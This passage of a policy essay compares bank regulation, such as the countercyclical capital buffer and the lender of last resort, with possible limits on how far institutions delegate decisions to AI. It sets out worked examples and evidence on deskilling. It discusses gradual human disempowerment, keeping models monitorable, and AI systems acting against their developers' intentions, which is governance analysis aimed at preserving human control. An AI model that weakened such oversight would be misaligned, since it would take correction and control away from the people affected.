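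The climate exercises were therefore more useful for exposing gaps in banks' knowledge than for setting a threshold. In a similar exercise for AI, regulators could ask ministries and hospitals how they would cope if they kept delegating to AI at the current pace for ten years. Climate supervisors could at least base their scenarios on tested physics linking emissions to temperature, whereas AI regulators have no comparable theory linking delegation to the loss of influence.

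### Limits lifted when a safeguard works

One way to avoid estimating the probability of disaster is to set a limit and lift it only when somebody has demonstrated a safeguard. In November 2026 Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, the chief executive and president of OpenAI, proposed this for the most advanced AI. According to Constantin, they want developers to show they have enough safeguards before passing each capability threshold. The first threshold should depend on whether people can still monitor what models do.

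Altman and Brockman's principle shifts the burden of proof from the regulator to the developer by keeping the limit in place until a developer has evidence of safety. Under an ordinary rule, a regulator needs evidence of danger to tighten the limit, and that evidence may come too late.

But somebody still has to choose the first limit, and Constantin notes that the proposal doesn't specify one. It also names no one to check compliance and sets no penalty for breaking the rules. The proposal needs a convincing test of the safeguard, too. Zach Stein-Perlman, in a comment on Manheim's post about the related plan for limits on pretraining loss, argues that nobody knows how to get strong evidence that it is safe to resume, even if it is, or is likely to find out soon. Manheim would start by stopping all training until developers have agreed on rules. If Stein-Perlman is right, such a limit would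 become either a permanent ban or a formality, depending on how strictly people judged the evidence.

The idea may work better for delegation, because the safeguards are easier to test. A government could allow an office to hand another type of decision to AI only after its staff had processed a week's cases without AI and caught a set share of planted errors. An inspector can observe both tests, and the office could repeat them every year. Setting the pass mark would still require judgement, but a failed test would take up some of one office's time, whereas finding the right capital ratio for banks took several national crises.

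### The wrong level and the wrong variable

A threshold can fail because it is set at the wrong level or because it measures the wrong thing. Banking rules had both problems in 2007. The capital requirement was too low, and the Basel Committee later raised the minimum for common equity from 2 percent of risk-weighted assets to 4.5 percent and added further buffers. But Northern Rock comfortably met its capital requirement and was about to increase its dividend a few weeks before the run. It failed because it depended on short-term funding, for which there was no international standard until regulators added one after the crisis.

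Regulators can correct a provisional limit set at the wrong level, provided that evidence arrives in time and the damage is reversible. The European Commission, for instance, can change the compute threshold in the AI Act without a new law, so it can lower the threshold if algorithms become more efficient. Because a regulator can start with a rough guess and improve it, the lack of past crises is less serious than it looks.

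Revising a threshold does not help if it measures the wrong variable. A regulator who changed a compute threshold every year would still not be measuring how much people delegate to AI. In OpenAI's post *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and Brockman say that limits should preserve "humanity's control over its own future", but the limits they propose apply to how capable AI is, not to how much people delegate to it.

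Financial regulators discovered the variable they were missing through a crisis. To discover one sooner, an AI regulator can collect several measures from the start, including some that trigger no rule. If the capability of the models in use stays level while clerks catch fewer planted errors each year, the regulator will know that a capability limit leaves out a relevant variable. The Commission can act on such a finding to some extent, because it can also change the indicators it uses alongside compute.

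Regulators also tend to loosen limits rather than tighten them, because a limit that is too strict soon draws complaints from companies that have lost business, while one that is too loose on a slow process may cause no visible harm for years. Drehmann and Juselius describe the same pressure in credit booms, when people are making money, more households can buy a home, and "this time it's different" sounds persuasive. So regulators should probably set a provisional limit on delegation on the strict side and loosen it only when an office passes its tests. If they start with a loose limit and plan to tighten it later, they will need evidence of harm, and by the time they have it, the offices may have lost the staff who could take the work back.

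## Countercyclical tools and one-directional dependence on AI

A regulator who has chosen a limit still has to decide when to tighten or relax it. Bank regulators do this partly through the countercyclical buffer, which banks build up in a lending boom and may use in a downturn. The method relies on booms ending, and growing dependence on AI may not end in the same way.

### From credit data to a buffer

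The Basel Committee's *Guidance for national authorities operating the countercyclical capital buffer* (2010) sets out three steps. The regulator first divides all lending to households and companies, whoever the lender is, by GDP. It then estimates the long-run trend of this ratio and subtracts it, which leaves the credit-to-GDP gap. The last step converts the gap into a suggested buffer, as a percentage of risk-weighted assets:

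Buffer = 2.5 × (gap − 2) ÷ 8

Under the formula, the buffer is zero when the gap is below 2 percentage points, rises linearly to 2.5 percent at a gap of 10, and stays there for larger gaps. A gap of 6 gives a buffer of 1.25 percent. The Committee chose 2 and 10 by looking at past crises. Because banks get up to a year to raise the capital, the Committee wanted the gap to pass 2 at least two or three years before a major crisis and to reach 10 before the crisis began.

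The trend comes from the Hodrick–Prescott filter, a standard tool in macroeconomics. If y is the ratio and g is the trend, the filter picks the values of g that make this total as small as possible:

Σ(yₜ − gₜ)² + λ Σ[(gₜ − gₜ₋₁) − (gₜ₋₁ − gₜ₋₂)]²

The first sum grows as the trend moves away from the data, and the second grows whenever the trend changes slope. The parameter λ sets the weight of the second sum. Economists usually set λ at 1,600 for quarterly business-cycle data. The Committee uses 400,000 for credit, so the trend bends very slowly. Each quarter's trend uses only the data available by that quarter.

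The Committee subtracted a trend because credit tends to grow faster than GDP for decades as a country's financial system develops, and it did not want banks to hold extra capital for that reason. This method can treat a lot of credit growth as normal. In the Committee's retrospective figures for Britain, credit rose from 102.8 percent of GDP in early 1999 to 121.4 percent in early 2004, while the suggested buffer stayed at zero. The buffer became positive in the third quarter of 2004 and reached its maximum two years later, a year before the run on Northern Rock.

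The formula is only a guide, partly because the trend is hard to estimate in real time. Regulators may set a different buffer if they explain why.

### Why release matters

Suppose a bank has risk-weighted assets of 1,000 and must hold capital of 8 percent plus a countercyclical buffer of 2.5 percent. It holds the required 105 and loses 25. If the buffer stays in force, the remaining 80 would support risk-weighted assets of only about 762, so the bank would come under pressure to cut lending by almost a quarter. If the regulator sets the buffer to zero, 80 is enough to support the full 1,000.

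Regulators announce increases in the countercyclical capital buffer up to 12 months ahead, but cuts take effect immediately. The Basel Committee's *Countercyclical capital buffers* (2026) describes it as the only buffer in the Committee's framework designed for regulators to release. It also says the buffer's main aim is to keep credit flowing in a crisis, and treats any slowing of the boom as a side benefit. If regulators could not release the buffer, it would amount to a higher capital requirement that they sometimes raised.

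However, regulators can release a buffer only if banks have already built it up. When the Covid-19 pandemic began, the countercyclical buffer in the EU's Banking Union, then made up of the euro-area countries, was about 0.1 percent of risk-weighted assets, according to a European Commission report carried by EU Monitor. Credit did not cause the pandemic, so regulators could not have foreseen it from a credit gap.

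### The same rule applied to a steady rise

Suppose a regulator applied the Basel rule to the share of decisions that a country's institutions delegate to AI, and that share started at 5 percent and rose by 5 points every year. A straight line fits this series perfectly and never changes slope, so both sums in the filter are zero. The trend therefore equals the share, which makes the gap and the buffer zero.

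The table continues the example. After ten years, the annual rise grows to 6 points, then 7, and so on up to 10, after which delegation stays at 90 percent. The calculation sets λ at 1,600, the value the Basel Committee uses where a country has only annual data.

| Year | AI's share of decisions (%) | Trend | Gap | Suggested buffer (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 25 | 25.0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 50 | 50.0 | 0 | 0 |
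| 11 | 56 | 55.3 | 0.7 | 0 |
| 12 | 63 | 61.2 | 1.8 | 0 |
| 13 | 71 | 67.6 | 3.4 | 0.4 |
| 14 | 80 | 74.9 | 5.1 | 1.0 |
| 15 | 90 | 82.9 | 7.1 | 1.6 |
| 16 | 90 | 89.0 | 1.0 | 0 |
| 17 | 90 | 93.8 | −3.8 | 0 |

The rule does respond to acceleration, but AI is making 71 percent of decisions by the time it does. When delegation levels off, the trend keeps rising and closes the gap within a year. The rule then drops its requirement completely, although AI still makes nine decisions in ten.

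The result depends partly on where the record starts. If the regulator includes ten earlier years in which AI made no decisions, the slope changes when delegation begins. The gap is then 3.4 points in the first year of delegation and peaks at 9.3 points in the seventh, when AI makes 35 percent of decisions. After that the trend catches up, and the gap falls to 3.1 points by the time AI makes every decision. The suggested buffer would fall from 2.3 percent to 0.3 percent while AI took over the remaining 65 percent of decisions.

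A different λ would change these figures but not the pattern, because the filter is designed to remove steady growth. That is reasonable for credit, where much of the steady growth is harmless, but not for gradual disempowerment, where the danger is steady growth in dependence on AI.

### Why delegation tends to keep rising

Credit growth limits itself because loans fall due, some borrowers default, and lenders who have lost money stop lending, often all at once. By contrast, an office that hands a task to AI has no set date by which it must take the task back.

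Danielsson and Uthemann (2025), in *How central banks can meet the financial stability challenges*, describe two pressures that increase delegation to AI in finance. The first is competitive pressure, which Kulveit and colleagues also describe. In finance it works against human checks in particular, because people cannot keep up with a system that works at machine speed. The second is growing trust. Firms first give AI simple, repetitive tasks, which suit it well. Its success persuades them to hand over harder ones, until they reach tasks it can't do. Danielsson and Uthemann compare this to the Peter principle, the idea that organisations promote people until they land in a job beyond their ability.

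An office may not notice when it has come to rely too much on AI. Suppose it handles 800 simple claims and 200 hard ones. Clerks make errors on 2 percent of the simple claims and 3 percent of the hard ones, while AI makes errors on 0.1 percent of the simple claims and 5 percent of the hard ones.

| Who decides | Errors on simple claims | Errors on hard claims | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clerks decide everything | 16 | 6 | 22 |
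| AI decides the simple claims | 0.8 | 6 | 6.8 |
| AI decides everything | 0.8 | 10 | 10.8 |

Handing over the hard claims was a mistake, but a manager who compares the new total with the old 22 will see a large improvement and have little reason to take those claims back.

Decisions in a crisis are among the hardest tasks in finance. Danielsson and Uthemann argue that AI will be least reliable for these decisions because it learns from past data and each crisis differs from earlier ones. They call this wrong-way risk, a term for activity that grows as it becomes more dangerous.

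Firms' promises to stop increasing their reliance on AI at a certain point may not hold. Danielsson (*AI and financial stability*, 2025) doubts that firms will keep their promise to always have a human in the loop if AI saves them enough money. He adds that nobody can simply switch off a system that others depend on, because the shutdown might do more damage than the fault.

These arguments are about incentives, and some reversals have occurred. Klarna, a Swedish payments company, started hiring people for customer service again in 2025 after relying heavily on AI. Countries have also given up technologies they depended on. Germany closed its nuclear power stations between 2011 and 2023, prompted by the Fukushima disaster. But Germany had other sources of electricity and still took twelve years. A reversal at one company barely changes how much a country delegates to AI, and a company that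 withdraws alone is at a competitive disadvantage. A regulator should therefore plan for delegation that rises and then levels off, without counting on a downturn.

### The Capability Surge Index

Pranav Mehta's *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* adapts the countercyclical buffer to AI by replacing the credit cycle with the pace of technical progress. Its Capability Surge Index tracks how fast Effective Compute-at-Risk, Mehta's measure of how much damage a model could do, is growing across the largest labs. Two faster signals supplement the index: models crossing danger levels officials declared in advance, and rising scores on tests of AI agents. Officials would tighten controls on labs when capability surges and relax them when progress slows. They would look back over weeks or a few quarters, a much shorter period than a credit cycle. They would make the final decision but have to justify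 it publicly against the index.

The index handles steady growth better than the credit gap does because it measures the rate of change without subtracting a trend. But if capability grows at a constant rate, the index stays constant. A trigger set below that rate would keep the countercyclical controls on permanently, and one set above it would never turn them on. Either way, the controls would not get stricter as capability accumulated.

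Mehta does not set trigger values, so suppose that controls tighten by one step after a year in which the capability measure grows by more than 20 percent, and loosen by one step after a year in which it grows by less than 10 percent. If the measure starts at 100 and alternates between growth of 50 percent and 5 percent, it reaches 150, 158, 236 and then 248. The controls tighten and loosen twice, so after four years they are back where they started, while capability is about two and a half times its starting level. Even if the tighter controls held each surge to 30 percent, the measure would end at 186.

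Slowing a surge is still useful because schools, courts and companies adapt slowly, and a sudden jump such as the 2026 change in pretraining loss leaves them little time. The countercyclical controls would also add to Mehta's other safety buffers, some of which depend on a model's compute and would remain during a plateau. One weakness is that Mehta scores autonomy and reach relative to the leading system, so officials would have to use the test results to notice a rise in autonomy across all labs.

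A plateau in capability is also an odd time to relax the rules if the concern is dependence. Organisations need years to find uses for a new model, so delegation may grow fastest after progress in the labs has slowed. There is also less reason to relax them than in banking, because Mehta's buffers hold nothing that officials could release to cover losses.

Mehta gives a political reason for relaxing the rules anyway. Rules that visibly loosen in calm periods are more likely to survive a change of government than rules that only tighten. This matters for a scheme that would start as a voluntary pilot and need legislation later. Mehta notes that even for the American process of designating systemically important financial firms, a 2026 proposal would partly reverse the tightening of 2023.

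European banking offers some evidence for this. Eurofi's *Macroprudential framework review* (2026) records a complaint at a March seminar that it was unclear why certain buffers and floors remained in place. A regulator replied that some countries, including Germany and parts of Scandinavia, had not yet resolved their problems with commercial property. An AI regulator would face the same complaint during a plateau in AI progress and would find it harder to point to unresolved losses. But the argument supports giving offices some way to earn lighter rules, which need not depend on the pace of progress. They could do so by proving that their staff can still do the work without AI.

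### Rules that respond to levels

Finance also has rules that respond to the size of a danger, whatever its trend. Most of the buffers European banks hold are structural, meaning they do not follow the cycle. The countercyclical buffer made up only about 5 percent of banks' buffer requirements in the Banking Union when the pandemic began, according to EU Monitor. Denmark's Systemic Risk Council links one structural buffer, the systemic risk buffer, to conditions such as the size of the banking sector and the concentration of its exposures (*The systemic risk buffer*). The ESRB (2018) proposed making this buffer the dedicated tool for system-wide risks that are not cyclical. A banking sector that is too large for its country is still too large when growth stops, so that is no reason to release the buffer. Heavy dependence on AI would be a similar condition.

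Regulators have also made the countercyclical buffer less dependent on the cycle. The Basel Committee's *Range of practices in implementing a positive neutral countercyclical capital buffer* (2024) reports that at least 17 jurisdictions had adopted, or were adopting, a buffer above zero for ordinary times, when risk seems neither high nor low. Their targets range from 0.5 percent in Greece to 2 percent in Britain, Sweden, the Netherlands and Poland. One motive was to have capital ready for shocks unrelated to credit, such as a pandemic. Another was doubt about whether regulators could recognise a build-up of risk in time. This slightly weakens Mehta's political argument, because many governments have accepted a requirement that applies in calm periods, although they can still release the buffer in a crisis.

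The doubt about whether regulators can recognise growing risk is stronger for AI, because no past crisis shows what a build-up looks like. A government could require people at every benefits office to decide a tenth of its claims without AI, whether or not delegation to AI was growing. This minimum would not get stricter as dependence grew, but it would remain in place even after the long-run trend caught up with the level of dependence.

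Fixed caps do more to limit a steady rise because they become harder to meet as the level rises. In 2015 Ireland capped most mortgages at 3.5 times the borrower's income. It also limited loans to a share of the home's value, from 90 percent for first-time buyers down to 70 percent for landlords. Higgins found that 39 percent of the previous year's mortgages would have broken at least one of these limits. As house prices rose in the following years, loans bunched at the caps. The caps stayed fixed, whereas a filter would gradually have absorbed a steady rise in borrowing into the trend.

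Jia's study of loan-to-value limits cites an International Monetary Fund finding that these limits are likely to bind less as house prices rise. The cap is a percentage of the house price, so the permitted loan grows as a boom raises prices. With a cap of 80 percent, a home worth €250,000 supports a loan of €200,000. If its price rises to €400,000, the permitted loan rises to €320,000. By contrast, a cap of 3.5 times income allows somebody earning €60,000 to borrow €210,000 at either price.

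A cap on delegation could have the same flaw. If AI may make at most half of an office's decisions, the office can split routine work into many small decisions, assign some of them to clerks, and let AI decide everything important. A requirement that staff be able to process a week's claims without AI is harder to weaken this way, because the week's claims do not depend on how much AI the office uses.

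Level rules also have drawbacks. Someone has to choose the level without past crises to guide them, and a cap set too low would block delegation that benefits people. Level rules also do nothing to slow growing dependence until it is already high. A regulator could address this by keeping a floor or cap in force and tightening it during a surge, much as bank regulators add the countercyclical buffer to permanent requirements.

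The timing would have to differ from banking, though. Bank regulators tighten requirements slowly and relax them quickly because a sudden shortage of credit is the urgent danger. Quickly relaxing limits on delegation to AI has no comparable benefit, and tightening them slowly gives offices time to become more dependent. But a regulator cannot tighten the limits abruptly once dependence is high. If AI makes 90 percent of an office's decisions and a new cap allows 60, people must take over 30 percent of the decisions, and the office may no longer employ enough staff to make them. A cap is much easier to enforce if it is in place before offices reach it.

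## The lender of last resort and why AI dependence has no equivalent

Bank regulators can tolerate a limit that is somewhat too loose because a central bank can still lend to sound banks after a panic starts. How strict the limits on delegation to AI should be depends partly on whether anyone could similarly rescue a society that had come to rely too heavily on AI.

### Lending in a panic

The doctrine of the lender of last resort comes mainly from Henry Thornton, a British banker who set it out in 1802, and Walter Bagehot, the editor of *The Economist*, who revived it in 1873. Humphrey's *Lender of Last Resort* traces their rules. In a panic, the central bank should lend freely, at a high interest rate, to any sound borrower with good collateral (assets the lender can keep if the borrower does not repay). It should let insolvent banks fail. It should announce these rules in advance, because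 depositors who know their bank can borrow have less reason to withdraw their money.

Bagehot argues in *Lombard Street* that a central bank should lend freely in a panic, but at a high rate. If it turns away a borrower with good collateral, the news spreads through the market within half an hour and makes the panic worse. The high rate is "a heavy fine on unreasonable timidity" that deters people who would borrow only as a precaution. Humphrey adds that it gives banks a reason to try every other source of money first.

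Suppose a bank has 10 in cash, 90 in sound loans and 95 in deposits, which leaves capital of 5. Depositors panic and withdraw 40. The bank's cash covers 10. To raise the other 30 quickly, it has to sell loans at 80 percent of their value, so it sells 37.5 of them and loses 7.5, which is more than its capital. If the central bank lends it the 30 instead, it doesn't have to sell the loans.

| | Before the run | After selling loans | After borrowing |
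|---|---|---|---|
| Cash | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Loans | 90 | 52.5 | 90 |
| Deposits | 95 | 55 | 55 |
| Debt to the central bank | 0 | 0 | 30 |
| Capital | 5 | −2.5 | 5 |

The forced sale bankrupts a sound bank, while the central bank's loan costs it only some interest.

A lender of last resort works because a panic is a shortage of money, and a central bank can create money. Paul Tucker, a former deputy governor of the Bank of England, writes in *The lender of last resort and modern central banking* that it can do so "at the stroke of a pen" as long as people trust the money to hold its value.

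In Bagehot's time, the Bank of England had less freedom, because the law limited how many notes it could issue. When the finance house Overend Gurney failed in May 1866, the Bank had a reserve of £5.8 million. It lent £13 million in the next few days, which used up the reserve, and the government had to let it exceed the legal limit.

### Illiquid and insolvent banks

The bank in the example was illiquid: it had enough assets to cover its debts but could not turn them into cash in time. If its loans had been worth only 80, it would have been insolvent, with assets of 90 against deposits of 95. A central bank loan would not have closed that gap of 5, but it would have let the quickest depositors withdraw all their money. That would have left a larger share of the loss to the other depositors, or to taxpayers if the collateral turned out to be bad. Tucker, in *Solvency as a Fundamental Constraint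 on LOLR Policy for Independent Central Banks*, therefore wants a firm rule against lending to banks that the central bank knows, or should know, to be "fundamentally bust or broken".

The distinction between illiquidity and insolvency is harder to apply in a crisis. In remarks the Bank of England publicised in 2009, Tucker called the liquidity and solvency explanations of the financial crisis "inseparable", because when markets become illiquid, asset prices fall and reduce banks' capital.

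Governments have other tools for insolvent banks. Deposit insurance repays ordinary savers if their bank fails, so they have little reason to run. In a resolution, the authorities take control of a failing bank and impose losses on its shareholders and some creditors while keeping its essential services running. The central bank may still have to lend afterwards because markets may not trust the bank even once it is solvent again, as Tucker argues in OMFIF's *Lender of last resort regimes must improve in wake of Credit Suisse* (2024).

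### The argument that AI has no backstop

Pranav Mehta's point that AI has no lender of last resort concerns systems that act against their developers' intentions. A similar argument applies to dependence on AI, even if every system does what its owner wants:

1. A backstop has to supply whatever has run short.
2. In a society that depends too heavily on AI, human skill, bargaining power and control over institutions have run short.
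3. Nobody can issue these on demand.
4. The state would have to organise any rescue, but as it comes to need its citizens less, it has less reason to do so.

Different kinds of failure create different shortages. If a supplier's system goes down, hospitals lack working AI, which a second supplier might be able to provide within hours. Sienicki and Sienicki note that redundancy and reliable fallbacks can make an automated economy more resilient. A government could act as a lender of last resort for outages by keeping its own computers and licensed copies of models ready. But gradual disempowerment can continue while every system works perfectly, and more AI would not help.

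A parliament can create legal rights overnight, so it is not entirely true that nobody can issue control on demand. It could require an official to approve every benefit decision or give workers seats on company boards. Some of these rights would have real effects, but an official who can no longer judge a benefit claim will probably approve whatever the AI system recommends. Building skill takes longer than creating legal rights. Kulveit and colleagues expect people and firms to stop investing in a skill once they think AI will take it over, so the supply of trained people could start to shrink before AI can do the job.

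A government could also store skill in advance, as the Victorian Bank of England stored gold and notes. Suppose a country has 200 benefits offices that would each need 100 clerks to work without AI, and the government pays a reserve of 500 clerks to stay in practice. The reserve can run five offices, which is enough if offices have problems one at a time. If all 200 use the same model and it proves faulty, they need 20,000 clerks. *The AI Resilience Gap* (2026) describes this kind of concentration in British finance, where many firms build services on the same few outside models and no firm can see or reduce the shared risk alone. The reserve of clerks would run out just as the Bank's reserve did in 1866, and the government could not supply more clerks by changing a legal limit.

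### Whether the state would want to help

Bagehot argued that the Bank of England, even without any public spirit, would have to help other banks in a panic to survive, because they kept their deposits there and would withdraw them if it left them to fail.

A state that lives on taxes from AI profits would lack this motive. Kulveit and colleagues warn that using one part of society to correct another can shift the burden to the part doing the correcting, which is under the same pressure. Besides income support, they give the example of a government that protects people from harmful AI-made content by deciding what is acceptable, and so gains power over how people understand the world. Giving individuals more power over the state also carries a risk, because it leaves the state more exposed to AI's effects on their beliefs.

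This part of the argument is a forecast and could be wrong, since democracies may survive after they stop needing their citizens. But if skill and bargaining power cannot be created on demand, even a willing government cannot provide a quick rescue. A government's motives matter more for a slow rescue, such as retraining a workforce over ten years, because several successive governments would have to support it.

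### Four emergency measures

Governments would still have some options in an emergency. Each restores something, but each becomes harder or more expensive as dependence grows.

| Measure | What it restores | What it leaves missing | Why dependence makes it harder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switching AI off | Human decisions, where staff remain | Skills that people have already lost | More work stops, and fewer people can train others |
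| Returning to an older model | Behaviour that people know better | Human skill and control | More tasks need abilities the older model lacks |
| Redistributing income | Spending power | Bargaining power as workers and taxpayers | Wages cover less of what people need |
| Emergency powers | The government's command over AI companies | Citizens' influence over the government | Officials need AI to exercise the powers |

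The disruption from switching AI off can grow faster than dependence on it. Suppose an office receives 1,000 claims a week and a clerk can decide 50, so it needs 20 clerks to work without AI. Training takes 26 weeks, and each experienced clerk can train two people at a time without falling behind. If AI was deciding 40 percent of the claims and the office kept 12 clerks, they can train the missing eight in one round, while 10,400 claims pile up. If AI was deciding 90 percent and only two clerks remain, they can train only four people in the first round. The office then needs three rounds, or a year and a half, and 44,200 claims pile up. Dependence is a little over twice as high in the second case, but the backlog is more than four times as large.

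Returning to an older model is much cheaper, and it is a sensible response to a fault in a new one if the supplier still offers the older model. But it leaves the office as dependent on AI as before.

Redistribution comes closest to what a central bank does, because both supply money to those who are short of it. Suppose wages fall from 60 to 20 percent of national income and the government wants to replace the whole loss. If national income stays the same, this takes half of all non-wage income. If AI has doubled national income and wages have fallen by the same amount, it takes only 22 percent. The state may therefore be able to afford the transfers, but they do not give people back the power to strike or to withhold taxes.

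A government with emergency powers could seize data centres or order a company to suspend a service. This might stop a dangerous system, but it moves power from companies to officials, not to citizens. *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* warns that a regulator with great power over AI labs could itself become the threat, for instance by forcing labs to install backdoors or by punishing those that fall out of political favour. It recommends review by the courts and laws that expire unless the legislature renews them. These are good protections as long as people still control the courts and the legislature.

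### More weight on prevention

Stricter preventive rules are easier to justify when there is no backstop. The rule in the earlier example costs 1 a year and halves the damage from a crisis that costs 100, so it is worth having if the annual probability of a crisis is above 2 percent. If a backstop could remove four fifths of the damage, the crisis would cost 20, and the rule would be worth having only if that probability were above 10 percent.

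The rule also has to require more, because an office with nobody to borrow clerks from would have to keep essential work going with its remaining staff until it had trained more people.

Tucker and Mervyn King, a former governor of the Bank of England, have proposed that each bank place enough collateral with the central bank in advance to cover all its short-term debts. According to OMFIF, one advantage is that this would show in quiet times which banks could not survive a run, while they could still change how they fund themselves. A yearly test of whether a benefits office can work without AI would have the same advantage, since an office that failed would still have time to recruit staff.

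### Moral hazard and the supplier that cannot close

Rescues create what economists call moral hazard, because people who expect to be rescued take more risk. Thornton warned that a central bank that relieved every bank in trouble would encourage recklessness. Thomson Hankey, a director of the Bank of England, went further and objected to the idea that the Bank should keep money ready for bankers who had tied up their own. Bagehot quotes him calling it "the most mischievous doctrine ever broached".

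This hazard should be smaller where no rescue is possible. A ministry that knows nobody can lend it clerks has more reason to keep its own. But there are other reasons for taking too much risk. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) distinguishes "charity hazard", where a possible bailout limits what a firm can lose, from "judgment-proofness", where a firm has too few assets to pay for the harm it might cause. An AI company can be judgment-proof whether or not anybody would rescue it. Similarly, a minister who dismisses the clerks may have left office by the time they are needed.

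Moral hazard would return if an AI supplier became so embedded that the government could not let it close. The government could rescue a bankrupt supplier by providing the money it lacks. According to the Open Markets Institute's *No Bailouts for Big Tech Billionaires*, OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, raised the idea of a federal "backstop" for investment in AI infrastructure in November 2025, though she soon said that the company was not seeking one. President Trump has since said that the United States might take stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic (Stan 2026, *Trump says the US might take a stake in OpenAI and Anthropic*). Owning shares in a supplier would give the government another reason to save it.

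In *No AI company is too big to fail*, Schiff (2026), a Democratic senator, wants Congress to rule out a bailout now. He suspects that investors are counting on one, as in 2008. The promise would be hard to keep if hospitals stopped working when an AI supplier closed. Tucker describes the same difficulty for central banks. If a central bank swears never to help insolvent firms and then gives way in a crisis, nobody will believe it the next time.

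The prospect of a bailout could also make the supplier's customers more dependent on AI. Suppose a hospital can spend 3 units a year to keep enough staff to work without AI. Each year there is a 5 percent chance that its supplier fails, and without those staff the hospital would then lose 100 units. The expected loss is 5 units a year, so keeping the staff is worthwhile. If the hospital thinks the government would save the supplier four times out of five, the expected loss falls to 1 unit, and it lets the staff go. The government has no way to rescue the hospital from the resulting dependence.

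Mehta and *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) both suggest stricter obligations for the most important AI companies. Britain already has a regime for critical suppliers to financial firms, and *The AI Resilience Gap* expects it to cover major AI companies. Such rules could make a supplier less likely to fail, and a resolution could keep its service running while its shareholders took the losses. But customers who expected the service to continue at the usual price would still have little reason to keep staff who can work without AI. The government could adapt Bagehot's high rate by announcing in advance that customers would have to pay several times the normal price for a rescued service, which would make keeping their own staff look cheaper.

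## Whether lost human capacity can be recovered

The lack of an emergency backstop would matter less if societies could rebuild lost capacity within a few years. Their chances depend on the kind of loss. A clerk can forget how to judge a benefit claim, an office can lose everyone who knew how to run it without AI, and citizens can lose the power to make a government change course. A clerk can usually relearn the job if somebody pays for the training, but citizens without influence may be unable to get that training funded.

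### Degrees of irreversibility

Some losses are costly to reverse, but people can rebuild the capacity if they spend enough. Others take longer to reverse than people can wait. A loss is impossible to reverse when the people who would have to decide on a recovery no longer have the power to do so.

The same loss of human capacity can be costly but recoverable in one institution, while in another the recovery would take too long. Suppose a land registry and a hospital pharmacy both have to switch off a faulty AI system, and each needs three months to find the money and then twelve months to retrain its staff. The registry can run 15 months late, although the delay would be costly, but the pharmacy's patients need their medicines the same day.

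An organisation has more time to recover lost skills if it discovers the loss before the system fails, but the work its staff produce with AI is a poor guide to what they can do alone. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) tested this with logic puzzles. People who had chosen to use AI later solved 3.42 puzzles a minute without it, compared with 3.86 for people who had not. Their results with AI overstated their unaided ability.

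Lost skills and technical knowledge can almost always be recovered, because people worked them out once and could work them out again. The main danger in losing them is how long that would take.

### Doctors who gave up AI

Recovery should be easier for people who once had a skill than for those who never learned it. *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* distinguishes deskilling, losing an ability one already has, from never-skilling, failing to develop one because AI did the work that would have taught it. According to *AI as Teammate* (2026), a paper on medical training, deskilling is in principle easier to repair because a hospital can bring back the practice that AI displaced. Simar Bajaj, a medical student and journalist, and Joseph Sakran, a trauma surgeon, also argue that a doctor who has forgotten how to reason may relearn it, but one who never learned may not be able to, as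 凤凰网's *专家警示医学生过度依赖AI* (2026) reports.

The best-known evidence of deskilling comes from colonoscopy. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help detect growths in the colon. They compared procedures done without AI in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, reports that the doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4 percent of 795 earlier procedures and 22.4 percent of 648 later ones. The 95 percent confidence interval for the fall is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points.

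The doctors weren't randomly assigned to use AI, so a change in the mix of patients or the season could explain part of the fall. In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, also warns against blaming AI alone. Even if AI caused the whole fall, the study can't show whether the skill comes back, because the doctors were still using AI for other patients.

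*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) reports a Norwegian trial that comes closer to testing recovery. The trial followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies. The doctors worked without AI, then with it, then without it again. The table shows how often they found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
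|---|---|---|---|
| 7 inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group's rate after AI differed significantly from its rate before. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the Polish decline may therefore fade once doctors stop using AI.

This is plausible, but the trial did not measure how well the doctors could work alone during the months when they were using AI. Their skill may have fallen and recovered, or it may never have fallen. The estimate for the experienced doctors is also too imprecise to rule out a fall from 28.3 to about 23 percent, nearly as large as the one in Poland. Three of the inexperienced doctors did 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the last phase. The inexperienced group as a whole had also gained well over a year of practice since the first phase, which could hide a loss of skill.

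Other colonoscopy research is mildly reassuring. Okumura and colleagues found that doctors' unaided detection did not decline over three years. The editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling* welcomes this finding, although Pedersen and colleagues point out that doctors may simply improve with time. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, found that training with AI improved doctors' later work, but they studied only six doctors.

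### Learners who relied on AI

Experiments on learning are mostly about never-skilling. In *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, Bastani et al. (2024) gave nearly a thousand high school students access to AI while they practised mathematics. One version worked like ordinary ChatGPT, and the other was designed to protect learning, for example by giving hints instead of answers. Practice grades rose by 48 percent with the ordinary version and 127 percent with the protective one. When the researchers took the AI away, students who had used the ordinary version did 17 percent worse than those who had never had AI. The protective version largely avoided this harm.

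The experiment is strong evidence that the tool's design matters, but it doesn't show whether the weaker students caught up after a few more weeks of ordinary lessons.

Working programmers can also learn less when they use AI. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) asked 52 programmers to complete two tasks with a library (a collection of ready-made code) that none of them had used before. A randomly chosen half had an AI assistant, and everyone then took a quiz without AI. The AI group averaged 50 percent and the other group 67 percent, according to Anthropic, and the gap was widest on questions about finding errors in code.

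Within the AI group, people who had AI write or fix their code averaged between 24 and 39 percent, while those who asked for explanations, or asked only about concepts, averaged between 65 and 86 percent. Each subgroup had two to seven members, who chose how to use the AI, so those who asked for explanations may already have been better learners. The session took about an hour, and Shen and Tamkin did not test anyone later. The programmers had no earlier skill with this library to lose, so the experiment cannot show how quickly an expert loses or recovers a skill.

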